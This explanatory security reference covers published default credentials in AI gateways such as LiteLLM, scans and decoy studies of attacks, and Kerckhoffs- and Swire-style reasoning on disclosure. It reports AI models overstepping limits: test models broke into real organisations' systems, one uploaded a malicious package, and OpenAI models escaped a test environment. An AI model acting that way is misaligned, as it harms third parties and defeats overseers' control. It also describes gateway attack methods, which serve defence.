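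According to Invicti, the models learned from code full of sample secrets and repeat them instead of generating new ones. This is plausible, although the study didn't trace any value back to a particular manual or repository. The origin hardly matters to an attacker, because a signing secret that a model gives to thousands of users is in effect a default credential, even though no vendor chose it or warns about it in a manual.

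The researcher demonstrated the consequences in a restaurant ordering application. When a customer logs in, the application issues a signed token recording their role. The signature works like the code on Sitecore's hidden field, so anyone who knows the secret can produce a valid token with any role. The researcher made an administrator token and gained control of orders and menus.

The 6% figure counts every application in which the value appears anywhere, and not all of them would be this easy to take over. These were also test applications that nobody had deployed, and the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The code was otherwise safer than the researcher expected, with few of the classic programming flaws. Invicti has an interest in the problem because it sells a scanner that looks for these secrets, but it also released the applications so that others can check the results.

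Adding a warning next to an unsafe value doesn't reliably help. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) examined models' similar habit of writing programs with "debug mode" switched on. This setting shows a program's internal details to whoever is using it, which helps developers but is risky on a public website. The largest class of flaws in the study made up 38.3% of all those found, and the vast majority of that class involved debug mode and visible error traces. Sometimes the model added a comment telling the developer to turn debug mode off before release. Developers still release software with it on, and serious leaks have followed. An instruction to replace a sample key depends on the reader's attention in the same way.

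Guides for connecting AI models to other services encourage users to put real secrets in places where they leak. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to reach outside tools and data. Since March 2025, the protocol has supported short-lived tokens with limited permissions. But Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many outside services don't support these tokens, so users have to supply long-lived API keys, often through an insecure configuration file.

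GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that popular MCP setup guides often recommend writing keys directly into configuration files. It also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. Google API keys were the most common type among the valid ones, at 19.2%, according to the full *State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*. Such a guide may contain no working credential itself, but the user replaces the blank in the example with a real key and then shares the file with the rest of the project. The count can't show how many of those users were following a guide, or how many would have done the same without one.

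Coding assistants may add to these leaks. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of code submissions made with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public submissions. It cautions against blaming the tool alone, because a person decides what to accept and publish. People who build with AI tools may also handle more API keys than other programmers.

### Why deleting the page doesn't help much

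Deleting a working credential from a manual, as Microsoft did with some sample machine keys in early 2025, is worth doing because it stops new readers from copying the value from that page. But a running server reads its own configuration file, and the sample value stays there until someone changes it. In 2025, the attacker in Mandiant's case used a key from guides that were by then at least eight years old.

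The value also survives in other places. Leon found Google's keys in one public web archive and used another to work out how long Google's own key had been online. Old manuals end up in the same archives. Developers also copy configuration files into their own repositories. Once a language model has learned a sample value, editing the original page doesn't remove it from the model. Mobile apps add more copies, because CloudSEK found that developers often carry the same key from one version of an app to the next.

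Deleting a published key from the documentation can even make things harder for honest operators. An attacker may have saved the old page, while an administrator can no longer check whether the company's key matches the published one. Microsoft dealt with this by publishing a list of hashes, which are fingerprints calculated from the known keys, and a script that checks a server's key against the list. Operators can find a match without Microsoft reprinting the keys.

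Even owners of exposed secrets are slow to replace them. When GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed were working in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Most of those were real secrets that had leaked. An operator who copied a sample key has even less reason to suspect a problem, because none of the operator's own secrets leaked.

Replacing the key may also come too late, because an attacker who has already used it may have installed another way in, which a new key won't remove. Microsoft therefore advises operators who find a published key on a web-facing server to investigate the whole machine and strongly consider wiping and reinstalling it.

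## How many AI systems still accept published defaults, and who tries them?

The most direct count covers one product, the AI gateway LiteLLM. In February 2026 the cloud security firm Wiz scanned 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example master key published in LiteLLM's setup guides.

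Of the 294 gateways that accepted the example key, 191 required no authentication. A gateway with no master key accepted every request, so these would also have accepted a random string or no key. The other 103 apparently did require a key, but it was the example key published in the documentation.

| What the gateway did | Gateways | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for no authentication | 191 | 6.2% |
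| Apparently asked for a key, and accepted the example key | 103 | 3.4% |
| Refused the example key | 2,780 | 90.4% |

An intruder needs LiteLLM's guides only for the 103 gateways that accepted the example key. The other 191 were open to anyone who found their address, regardless of what LiteLLM published. If LiteLLM had deleted the example key from its guides, some operators who copied it might have set no key, leaving their gateways even easier to enter.

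The 2,780 gateways that rejected the example key weren't necessarily safe. Some may have had another weak or published key, and the reported figures cover only the example key.

### How far the count can be trusted

A scan from the internet misses every private gateway, and there are probably many. In Wiz's own data, roughly a third of cloud environments had LiteLLM. An operator who believes that only colleagues can reach a gateway has less reason to replace an example key, so the share of gateways that still accept one could well be higher inside company networks. Wiz could not have seen Tarnbrook's gateway until a colleague connected it to the internet. Until then, the example key would still have worked for any employee, or for an intruder who had already broken into another machine in the office.

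Decoys could instead make the figure too high. Security firms run fake gateways that deliberately accept well-known keys to see who tries them, and a scanner may count these as real gateways with careless operators. If 50 of the 294 had been decoys, the share among the real gateways would have been about 8.1%.

The count also gives every gateway equal weight, though some may have been abandoned experiments with no provider keys and others may have served whole companies. It dates from February, and since then some owners have presumably replaced their keys, others have installed new gateways, and LiteLLM has changed its software. Only a second scan would show how the share has changed.

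Wiz sells cloud security, so it benefits when people worry about exposed gateways. But testing whether a gateway accepts a given key is simple and leaves little room for interpretation. The 9.6% is good evidence that the problem was common among public LiteLLM gateways early in 2026, but it isn't a rate for AI systems in general.

### What the master key opens

The master key gives an intruder the administrator's powers, but it also has other uses. LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key* explains that the gateway signs administrators' login sessions with it and, in some installations, encrypts the stored provider keys with it. LiteLLM uses the master key for that encryption if the operator hasn't set a separate secret, called the salt key. In those installations, if the master key is the published example, anyone with a copy of the database, perhaps from a stolen backup, could decrypt the provider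 keys without contacting the gateway.

An administrator can also make the gateway run other programs, because some of the tools that LiteLLM connects to models through MCP are programs that the gateway starts on its own machine. The Hacker News (2026) describes this as a design trade-off that the security patches leave in place, and concludes that anyone who gains administrator access can effectively run code on that machine.

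Wiz found a flaw that made this easier still in versions before 1.82.0, which was released in February 2026. Anyone using a default key that the owner hadn't changed could take full control of the gateway's container, the isolated environment it runs in, with a single request. Administrators can also tell the gateway to forward traffic to any address, including the internal service that issues temporary credentials to a cloud machine. Wiz accepts that this works as intended when administrators are trustworthy, but that trust isn't justified when the administrator's password is published in a manual. The owner could therefore face losses across their wider cloud account, as well as an unexpected AI bill.

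A case from October 2026 shows how far an intruder can get with one master key, though the key was leaked, not a published default. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* recounts the LiteLLM project's own analysis. On 27 May, a configuration file went into a public code repository with the master key to a deployment of the project's experimental agent platform. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but the master key stayed valid.

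On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform, where they found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the whole organisation. That token let them change all of LiteLLM's code repositories, and they then obtained tokens from two engineers who could release new versions. The project normally required approval from a locked device before a release, but earlier that week it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could make one. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

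The malicious version appeared on the main Python package registry on 21 October, stayed available for an hour and 41 minutes, and was downloaded about 49,000 times. It collected credentials from the machines it reached, including the provider keys in LiteLLM databases. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own release system had built and signed the package, so checking the signature would not have revealed a problem.

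The leak did this much damage only because several other failures followed it. A master key to an ordinary company's gateway wouldn't normally lead to the software's release system. But the attacker needed only a valid key for the first step, and anyone who had read the guide had one for the 103 gateways in Wiz's scan.

### What LiteLLM printed, and what it prints now

LiteLLM's older guides gave the example key with varying amounts of warning. *Gateway Quickstart* put it in a configuration file and in the first test request, and never told readers to replace it. *Best Practices for Production* told readers to use its sample configuration in production. That sample also contained the key, followed by a comment asking readers to enter their own.

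The ready-made file for starting a gateway with its database had a much better warning. In comments at the top, LiteLLM called the credentials placeholders for local evaluation and told operators to set long random values before any real use. But the same comments included a one-line command that fetched the file from the web and ran it without saving a copy. An operator who pasted that command could start a gateway on the example key without opening the file that contained the warning. The file also exposed the gateway on the machine's network address, so other computers could reach it unless a firewall blocked them.

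Wiz said in its analysis of 9 September 2026 that LiteLLM still shipped with the example key in two common installation methods and used it throughout the quickstart guides. The current quickstart has the operator generate a random master key when starting the gateway, and LiteLLM's *Production Best Practices* shows a blank for the operator to fill in. The gateway now won't start if the master key is missing, empty or identical to the published value, which LiteLLM says was "widely advertised" in its own documentation and tutorials. LiteLLM doesn't date the change, but if Wiz's description was accurate, it came after 9 September.

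The new check covers both groups of gateways in Wiz's scan, those with no key and those with the example key, but only once their operators upgrade. Operators who never replaced a sample key may also be slow to install updates.

Upgrading also takes some care, because if a gateway encrypted its provider keys with the old master key, replacing that key without re-encrypting them would make them unreadable. When LiteLLM blocks startup, it counts the affected values and prints instructions. At the next start, it re-encrypts the values under the new key. LiteLLM advises operators to back up the database first.

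Some fixed values remain in the documentation. LiteLLM's *Production rollout*, the current guide for enterprise customers, leaves the master key blank but prints a sample database password and a sample salt key. The password is little use to outsiders who can't reach the database. The salt key is a bigger problem because LiteLLM tells operators not to change it once they have added a model. An operator who copies the sample and notices only after adding models would have to re-enter every stored credential under a new key.

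Projects that package LiteLLM can add their own defaults. Laradock, a collection of ready-to-run services for web developers, documents a fixed master key for its LiteLLM installation. LiteLLM says its start-up check compares the key with the value in LiteLLM's own documentation, so the check may not catch a key that another project chose.

### Who tries the published key

Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* analyses 2,721 requests that its decoy gateways received from 21 addresses between 7 April and 1 June 2026. In 2,704 of them, the sender tried to make the gateway send its master key to a server the attackers controlled. In another 16, the sender tried to get the cloud credentials of the machine running the gateway, and in the remaining one, the sender tampered with a stored model's settings.

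Those 21 addresses probably represent far fewer than 21 attackers. Nineteen took part in the attempts to steal master keys. Each appeared on a single day and typically sent exactly 159 requests, all under the same false browser identity. The stolen keys would have gone to one of two collection servers. Zenity attributes the pattern to one automated tool that changed addresses. Three of the addresses were on other security firms' lists of malicious senders. All three belonged to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which Zenity takes as a sign that cloud accounts were abused.

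Since each address was active for only one day, the sweep ran on at most 19 of the 56 days. That looks like one or two operators coming back repeatedly. Zenity doesn't give the number of decoys, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how often an average gateway would receive such a visit.

The request that Zenity reproduces authenticated with LiteLLM's example key, and only the collection server varied between senders, so nearly all of the 2,704 requests probably used that key. Zenity's laboratory tests showed that only gateways with the example key or no master key would have carried out the instruction. These were the two groups Wiz had counted in February. At the rate Wiz found, an attacker trying 1,000 public gateways would have found about 96 open.

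The gateway also had to be running a vulnerable version. LiteLLM had fixed one form of the flaw in 2024, but the fix left a second route open, and Zenity could still steal a key from version 1.82.0. A version from 27 April 2026, nearly three weeks into the recorded attacks, blocked the method.

The theft would rarely have given the attackers a new secret. A gateway that accepts the example key would normally have sent back that same key, which they already knew, and a gateway without a master key had none to send. A more likely benefit is a list of open gateways, since any reply to the collection server would identify one. The attackers could then go after more valuable secrets, and Zenity warns that the same method could extract the other keys a gateway holds.

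A second decoy study suggests that attackers try more than one published key. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* examined attacks on a flaw that let even a user with read-only rights change the gateway's configuration. The traffic overwhelmingly used either no key or one of several default master keys. Zenity saw no low-privilege keys, though one would have been enough. Presumably the attackers had a list of known master keys and found it easier to try those first.

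Some intruders look for the master key even after they have broken in by other means. Wiz's decoys recorded intruders searching a running gateway's memory for the key and checking which models the gateway could reach, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. An intruder who has the key can use it to get back in after the owner has fixed the original flaw.

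Replacing a default key therefore removes only one of several routes in. On 7 July, Wiz's decoys recorded attackers using a flaw that let them reach a gateway's connected tools with a worthless credential. LiteLLM had released the fix ten weeks earlier, but the flaw's public record didn't appear until 8 July. Expert Insights still considers the default key "the more durable problem", with good reason, since before the new start-up check an operator could install every update for years and still have the example key.

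None of these figures measures how many owners lost money or data. The decoys recorded attempts, and the scan counted open gateways. Vulnerability databases don't provide that number either, partly because some vendors don't classify setup mistakes as vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on such a mistake, such as not setting a master key. LiteLLM offers $500 to $1,500 for a way to get into a gateway without authenticating, but nothing for finding one of the 191 gateways whose owners had set no key. Sitecore and SAP did treat their published credentials as product flaws, so those cases have official records and severity scores.

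### Other AI products

AI companies have also left systems open in ways that don't involve default credentials. But Acropolis, an Airship AI platform that manages video and sensor data for police and security customers, had a default credential in the strict sense, for an administrator account. The flaw's public record from 2025 describes what an attacker could do with the account but includes no report of a break-in.

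PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building teams of AI agents, included an older server with authentication switched off by default, so anyone who could reach the server could run the owner's agents. There was no published password to copy, so the case resembles the 191 open LiteLLM gateways more than the 103. In May 2026, the security firm Sysdig recorded a scanner looking for PraisonAI servers less than four hours after the flaw became public. The scan shows that someone was interested in the servers, but doesn't show that any harm was done.

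The hiring chatbot that McDonald's used is the best-known of these cases but the least relevant to published defaults. In 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into an administrator account at Paradox.ai, the company that built the chatbot, by guessing a very weak password. Together with a second flaw, the account gave them access to records of as many as 64 million job applications. Paradox.ai said that nobody except the researchers had used the account. Nothing suggests that the password came from a manual, so better documentation wouldn't have prevented the exposure.

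The largest counts are of model servers that require no authentication. By default, Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has no authentication but accepts requests only from the same machine. If an operator opens it to the network without adding protection, anyone can use it. In January 2026, the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over roughly ten months, so the number online on any one day was smaller.

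That figure is much larger than Wiz's 294, but the two shouldn't be added together or compared as rates. A stranger who finds an open Ollama server can use the owner's computing power, and perhaps any tools connected to it. A LiteLLM master key may also give access to paid accounts with several providers. For documentation writers, the Ollama count mainly shows that an AI system can be exposed without a published credential.

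### Do AI agents raise the risk?

An AI agent adds very little to an attack that tries a well-known key such as LiteLLM's. The attackers Zenity described sent nearly identical requests from one automated tool, and an ordinary script can do that thousands of times a day. Agents could make more difference with the many obscure products that nobody has written a script for. An agent could recognise an unfamiliar login page, find the product's manual, look up the default and try it. A person can do the same but probably won't bother for a product with forty users, while an agent might, because reading another manual takes it so little time.

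Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 give some evidence about how models behave when they try to break into a system. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had set its models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine and retrieve hidden text, and had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, the models did have access, and in six runs they got into the real systems of three organisations.

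The models exploited basic flaws, such as weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints, rather than complex ones. A default credential is one kind of weak password, but Anthropic doesn't report published defaults as a cause of any of the three incidents.

In the incident with the widest search, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application using credentials from an exposed debug page and a well-known technique for attacking databases, then stopped after identifying the company as real. The incident shows that a model may search very widely for an easy way in when its intended route fails. One break-in among 9,000 targets isn't a success rate, because the model didn't try to break into as many as it could.

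In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 found what looked like a company's setup instructions for new developers, which told them to install a software package that didn't exist. The model inferred that if someone published a package under that name, every developer who followed the instructions would run its code. With considerable effort, it opened an account on the real public registry and uploaded a malicious package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

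The model read a setup guide as an attacker would, looking for the step that would go wrong if readers followed it exactly. However, the guide belonged to a fictional company in the exercise, and the weakness was a missing package. The incident shows that a current model can use a mistake in setup instructions to break into a system, but it is not an example of a model looking up a default password in a vendor's manual and using it.

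These incidents may be a poor guide to attacks by ordinary criminals, because the models had instructions to attack something and mostly believed that their targets were part of the exercise. They also ran without the filters and monitoring on Anthropic's public products, which the company says would have blocked what they did. Criminals using a commercial model would have to get past such safeguards. They could avoid them by running an open-weight model, but it might be less capable.

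More capable models don't necessarily make published defaults more important. OpenAI disclosed in the same month that its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An attacker whose model can find new flaws has less need for a password from a manual. But trying that password takes much less effort than finding a flaw, and Anthropic's models got in by basic methods. Defaults will probably remain worth trying as long as a noticeable share of systems accept them.

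Defenders can use the same abilities. Wiz used Claude Code to examine LiteLLM's code while looking for the flaws it reported in September. An operator could ask an agent to compare a live configuration with the product's old manuals and flag any value that appears in both.

Finding out how often attackers' agents already consult manuals is much harder. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, so victims' reports will miss some cases. A server's log may show that someone tried a default key, but the entry can look the same whether the visitor was a person, a script or an agent. Zenity's decoys can't show whether an attacker read LiteLLM's guide either, because the example key was so widely known that the attacker could have learned it elsewhere.

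Researchers could also try a different kind of decoy, publishing a manual for a decoy product with a new key that appears nowhere else and waiting for somebody to try it. Any attempt would show that the visitor, or whoever supplied the key, had got it from that page. If researchers did this for a hundred obscure products and the same visitor tried the right key on most of them within an hour, it would be unlikely that a person had found the keys by reading the manuals one by one.

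## When does leaving out a detail reduce the risk?

Leaving out a detail reduces the risk if attackers would have trouble finding it elsewhere and honest readers don't need it. Few details about AI systems meet both conditions. For example, an attacker can find a gateway's open port with a scan, and operators need to know about an unsafe default more than anyone else. But some secrets do protect a system for a while, and specialists have argued about which ones since the nineteenth century.

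### The case against relying on secrecy

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for its telegrams. The second, in the English version in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". People now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

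Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army has to give its code books and machines to many people, and the enemy might capture a book or machine in any battle. Under his third requirement, the correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like, so if the enemy learns it, the army only needs a new key. But an army that depends on a secret machine has to replace every machine once the enemy captures one.

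The same reasoning applies to Sluice, the invented gateway. Its makers, its customers and anyone who opens its public code repository can learn how it works, and Tarnbrook can't undo that. But Tarnbrook can replace its own master key in an afternoon. The sample master key is a problem because it works as a key but is as widely known as the design.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the method, but they don't have to publish it. Secrecy is then an extra obstacle, and the system stays secure if the method leaks. The principle therefore doesn't settle whether a company should publish the cutoff of its safety filter, which depends on who would gain more from knowing it.

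### The case for some secrecy

Law professor Peter Swire examined this question in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, his note announcing the paper, Swire (2004) wrote that computer experts like to say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers and spies say that loose lips sink ships.

Swire argues that each saying is right where its assumptions hold. Open-source programmers assume that attackers learn little from disclosure, while defenders learn a lot because reviewers find flaws and users find out what to fix. Military planners assume the opposite. Swire therefore considers separately how much a disclosure would help attackers and defenders, which gives four situations. The last column of the table applies them to AI systems.

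| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Open source | How a gateway checks permissions |
| High | Low | Military | Which gateways are decoys |
| High | High | Information sharing | A flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed yet |
| Low | Low | Public domain | The programming language of a gateway |

Swire also explains why secrecy tends to work better on a battlefield than on a computer network. A pit covered with leaves may stop the first attacker, but if that attacker escapes and warns the others, the leaves are useless unless the defender can dig a new pit somewhere else. In Swire's model, hiding a defence works best when attacks are rare, attackers learn little from each one and don't share what they learn, and the defender can change the defence before the next attack.

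*Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, calls Swire's model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks each factor only as high or low. The post highlights *L*, how much an attacker learns from each attack, and surveillance as a case where secrecy helps a great deal. People under surveillance usually get no sign of it, so they can't learn what the watchers see.

Leaving out details about access paths to AI systems usually does little to reduce the risk, because attackers can work them out by trial and error. The automated tool that Zenity's decoys recorded could try a well-known key on one gateway after another and learn each time whether it worked, with almost no effort. Leaving out details about monitoring helps more, because an attacker whose request gets through can't tell whether nobody noticed or an analyst is reading it.

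Swire concluded that computer security and physical security don't differ in any necessary way. Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, called this "simply wrong", because people know whether someone stole their chair today but not whether someone hacked them. This good objection weakens the case for secrecy on computers, since an owner who doesn't know that a secret has leaked won't change it, even if changing it would be easy.

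Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected to treating disclosure as the release of every detail, which even supporters of disclosure don't recommend. A writer can publish how a gateway checks permissions without mentioning the decoys. It makes more sense to decide about each detail separately than to be for or against openness in general.

### Do component lists give attackers a roadmap?

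One long-running dispute concerns the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components and usually their versions. Developers rarely write a whole program themselves, so a product like Sluice might contain hundreds of components from other projects.

Opponents of publishing these lists say the lists help attackers. When a flaw in one component becomes public, an attacker with a collection of lists could find the affected products in seconds, perhaps before the vendors have fixed them. The lists also show which small, poorly defended projects a product depends on, and so where a malicious update would spread. If a program runs only on its owner's servers, an attacker would find it hard to compile such a list from outside.

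Supporters, including NTIA, which led the US government's early work on the lists, accept that attackers can use them but argue that defenders gain more. Attackers can identify many components by examining a copy of the program, and they often attack without checking. After a flaw in the logging component Log4j became public in December 2021, attackers sent malicious text to servers across the internet without finding out which ones used Log4j. The servers' owners needed a list more, because many didn't know which of their products contained the component.

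The opponents have a point about some products. Tarnbrook built its claims assistant in-house and has never released the code, so a list of the assistant's components would save an attacker real work. But Sluice's code is public, so a component list would save an attacker a few minutes at most.

Tarnbrook could also give the list to its larger customers under contract without posting it on the web. Swire calls this information sharing, where disclosure would help both attackers and defenders, so the defender limits who receives it. A list sent to many companies will probably leak eventually, so Tarnbrook would still have to replace flawed components promptly.

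### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 helps test whether secret names protect a system. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would let a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in software. It restricted access because hackers could use the same abilities. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

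According to the extract in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The screenshots and demonstration are strong evidence that the group had access. The evidence for how it got in is weaker, because demonstrating a working model doesn't show how the group gained access to it.

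Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes more of the person's explanation. The group belonged to a Discord channel that hunts for information about unreleased models. It made an educated guess about Mythos Preview's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. Details of that format had leaked in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that works with several AI developers. The person also had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them for another company. The group reportedly stuck to tasks like building simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

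Anthropic confirmed much less. It told CBS News that it was looking into a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's environment and had detected no breach beyond that environment (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The statement doesn't cover the guess, the naming format or the breach at Mercor.

In August, Anthropic's second Risk Report described an incident involving contractors at data-labelling vendors. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few of them had exploited a flaw to get an API key (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The flaw was in a data collection platform, and the contractors gained access through the vendor environment, not Anthropic's main API (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). They reached no model weights or customer data.

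| | Bloomberg's account | Contractor incident in the Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A contractor and others from a Discord group | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Method | The contractor's own permission and a guessed location | An API key obtained through a flaw in a platform |
| Time with Mythos Preview | From 7 April to at least 21 April | Roughly two weeks |
| Other models | Several unreleased ones | Models outside the contractors' assigned work |
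| How it ended | The group still had access when Bloomberg published | Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it |

Bloomberg's story and the August disclosure probably describe the same event. The model, the month and the length of access match, both involve a vendor's environment, and the outside tip could have been a reporter's question. But the methods differ, since one account involves permission a contractor already held and the other a key taken through a flaw. Bloomberg's source may have left out a step, or two groups may have found weaknesses at Anthropic's vendors in the same few weeks. The Next Web, rud.is and Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, all describe the August disclosure without linking it to Bloomberg's story, so the match is an inference.

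### Would secret names have stopped it?

If Bloomberg's account is right, a less predictable name would have made the guess harder. Someone who knows the usual format might find a new model in a few dozen tries. A random name of 16 lower-case letters and digits has 36¹⁶ possibilities (about 8 × 10²⁴), too many for anyone to find it by guessing.

Everyone who uses a model needs its name, so the name turns up in logs, invoices and code. Kerckhoffs described this problem with secrets that too many people share. A breach at another company reportedly exposed Anthropic's naming format, and Anthropic couldn't have prevented that by editing its own documents. An attacker may not need to guess a name, since some services list the available models for anyone with a valid API key. Leon's team got such a list from Gemini with an exposed Google key.

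A permission check, like the one PayPal's gateway makes on every request, blocks any model the caller isn't allowed to use, even if the caller has the exact name. If Anthropic had limited the contractor to the models needed for the job, and the server had enforced that limit, it would have refused a request with a correctly guessed name. If the contractor's permission covered every model under evaluation, the check would have allowed the request, and Anthropic would have needed to narrow the permission.

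The name matters even less in the Risk Report's account, because the contractors had a key and their access depended on what it allowed. If the platform needed Mythos Preview for legitimate work, its key would have passed a permission check too. To stop the contractors, Anthropic would then have had to fix the flaw that exposed the key or make the key work only from the platform's own machines. In both accounts, permissions and the protection of keys would have done more to prevent access than keeping names secret.

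### A sorting test

The test below is this reference's own, though it borrows from Kerckhoffs and Swire. It consists of three questions about a single detail.

Leaving out a detail protects very little if an attacker could learn the same thing by brief probing. Brief probing here means about an hour of investigation by an outsider who has ordinary tools and other public sources, but not the document or a credential.

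*Can the owner easily change the detail if it leaks?* Kerckhoffs treated the key differently from the machine because the key is easier to change. If a detail would be hard to change, the owner shouldn't let the system's safety depend on keeping it secret. Aitel's objection applies here too, so the owner also needs a way to notice a leak.

*Does a reader need this detail to operate the system safely or to judge its safety?* The answer may differ for operators, customers and regulators. Sometimes readers need only a fact that follows from the detail.

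The writer should publish a detail that is at all useful to readers if probing would reveal it anyway or attackers can't use it. If a detail is dangerous only because of a weakness that the owner can repair, the writer should publish it after the fix. If a detail will stay useful to attackers but some people need it, the owner should share it in confidence with those people. If many people or installations depend on the same secret, the makers should change the design so that it no longer needs the secret, because they can't replace the secret everywhere once it leaks.

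Anthropic's August report contains a good example of disclosing a gap after fixing it. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access. According to The Next Web, Anthropic added in a footnote that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. An attacker reading that in March would have learned where to apply, but by August the filters were on, and other developers could use the information to look for a similar gap.

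The test covers only security. A company may also withhold details for commercial or legal reasons, but a document should not present these as security reasons.

### Ten details of one gateway

Suppose Tarnbrook decides to publish a system card for its claims assistant and lists ten details about its Sluice gateway and the systems around it. Tarnbrook has added its own fraud filter and a monitoring system that alerts staff to suspicious requests.

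| Detail | More than brief probing would give? | Cheap to change? | Who needs it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway's web address | No | No | Staff, to log in | Publish |
| The product's name, Sluice | No | No | Customers, to look up known flaws | Publish |
| How long Sluice keeps conversations | Yes, but of little use | Yes | Customers, to judge the risk to their data | Publish |
| The exact version of Sluice, now two updates behind | Yes | Yes, by updating | Customers, to judge how well Tarnbrook maintains it | Publish after a fix |
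| The name of an unreleased Fenwick model on trial | Yes | No | Staff who are testing it | Publish after a fix |
| The sample master key, still in use | Yes | Not for every customer who copied it | Nobody needs a shared value | Abolish |
| Tarnbrook's Fenwick key | Yes | Yes | Only the gateway | Share in confidence |
| The components of Tarnbrook's own assistant | Yes | No | Security staff and large customers | Share in confidence |
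| The fraud filter's cutoff | Depends on the filter | Yes | Outside testers | Share in confidence |
| A known gap in monitoring | Yes | No | Regulators and customers | Share in confidence, then publish after a fix |

Tarnbrook can't really hide the web address. When a website gets a certificate for encrypted connections, the issuer normally records the site's name in a public log. Anyone who opens the address sees Sluice's login page, which reveals the product's name. Naming Sluice in the system card therefore gives strangers little help. It would tell customers something new, because they have no reason to visit that page.

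The version number is more useful to an attacker because Tarnbrook is behind on updates, and Sluice's makers have published what those updates fix. Installing the updates would solve this, and the number would then mostly show that Tarnbrook keeps its software up to date. If Sluice gives its version to any visitor, as some programs do, Tarnbrook gains nothing by leaving the number out, even before it updates.

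The unreleased model poses the same problem as Mythos Preview, on a smaller scale. Before anyone writes down the model's name, Fenwick should make sure its server refuses requests from anyone outside the trial. Fenwick may still want to keep the name secret until the launch, but for commercial reasons rather than security.

The sample master key and the Fenwick key are both secrets, but Tarnbrook is the only customer with this Fenwick key and can cancel it the same day. Sharing it in confidence here means putting it only in the gateway's secret store. Tarnbrook has to replace its own copy of the sample master key immediately, and Sluice's makers have to stop supplying the same value to everyone.

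### The filter's cutoff

The first hard case is Tarnbrook's fraud filter. It scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks anything at 0.80 or above.

The number 0.80 is almost useless to someone who can't see the scores, because it doesn't show which requests fall below it. It becomes useful if Tarnbrook built the filter from a public model, because an attacker can then run a copy, score as many drafts as they like without Tarnbrook seeing the failed ones, and send only one that will pass.

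Even in that situation, secrecy gives little protection. An attacker with a copy of the filter could send test requests with known scores and halve the possible range for the cutoff each time. After seven requests, the range would be 1/2⁷, or less than 0.01 wide. In Swire's terms, the attacker learns too much from each attack for the secret to last. Tarnbrook can keep the cutoff secret for longer by suspending accounts after a few blocked requests, which limits the attacker's attempts and helps more than leaving the number out of a document.

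Honest readers need to know how often the filter is wrong, not its exact cutoff. Suppose that in Tarnbrook's tests the filter blocks 95 of 100 fraudulent requests and 1 of 200 honest ones. At 2,000 honest requests a day, it would mistakenly block about ten. Customers can plan around that figure, but they couldn't work it out from the cutoff of 0.80. Outside testers are an exception, since they may need the exact cutoff to repeat the measurement.

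Tarnbrook should publish the error rates and the kinds of request it blocks, and give the cutoff to its testers in confidence. If the cutoff leaks, Tarnbrook can change it in a minute, although a stricter setting will also block more legitimate requests.

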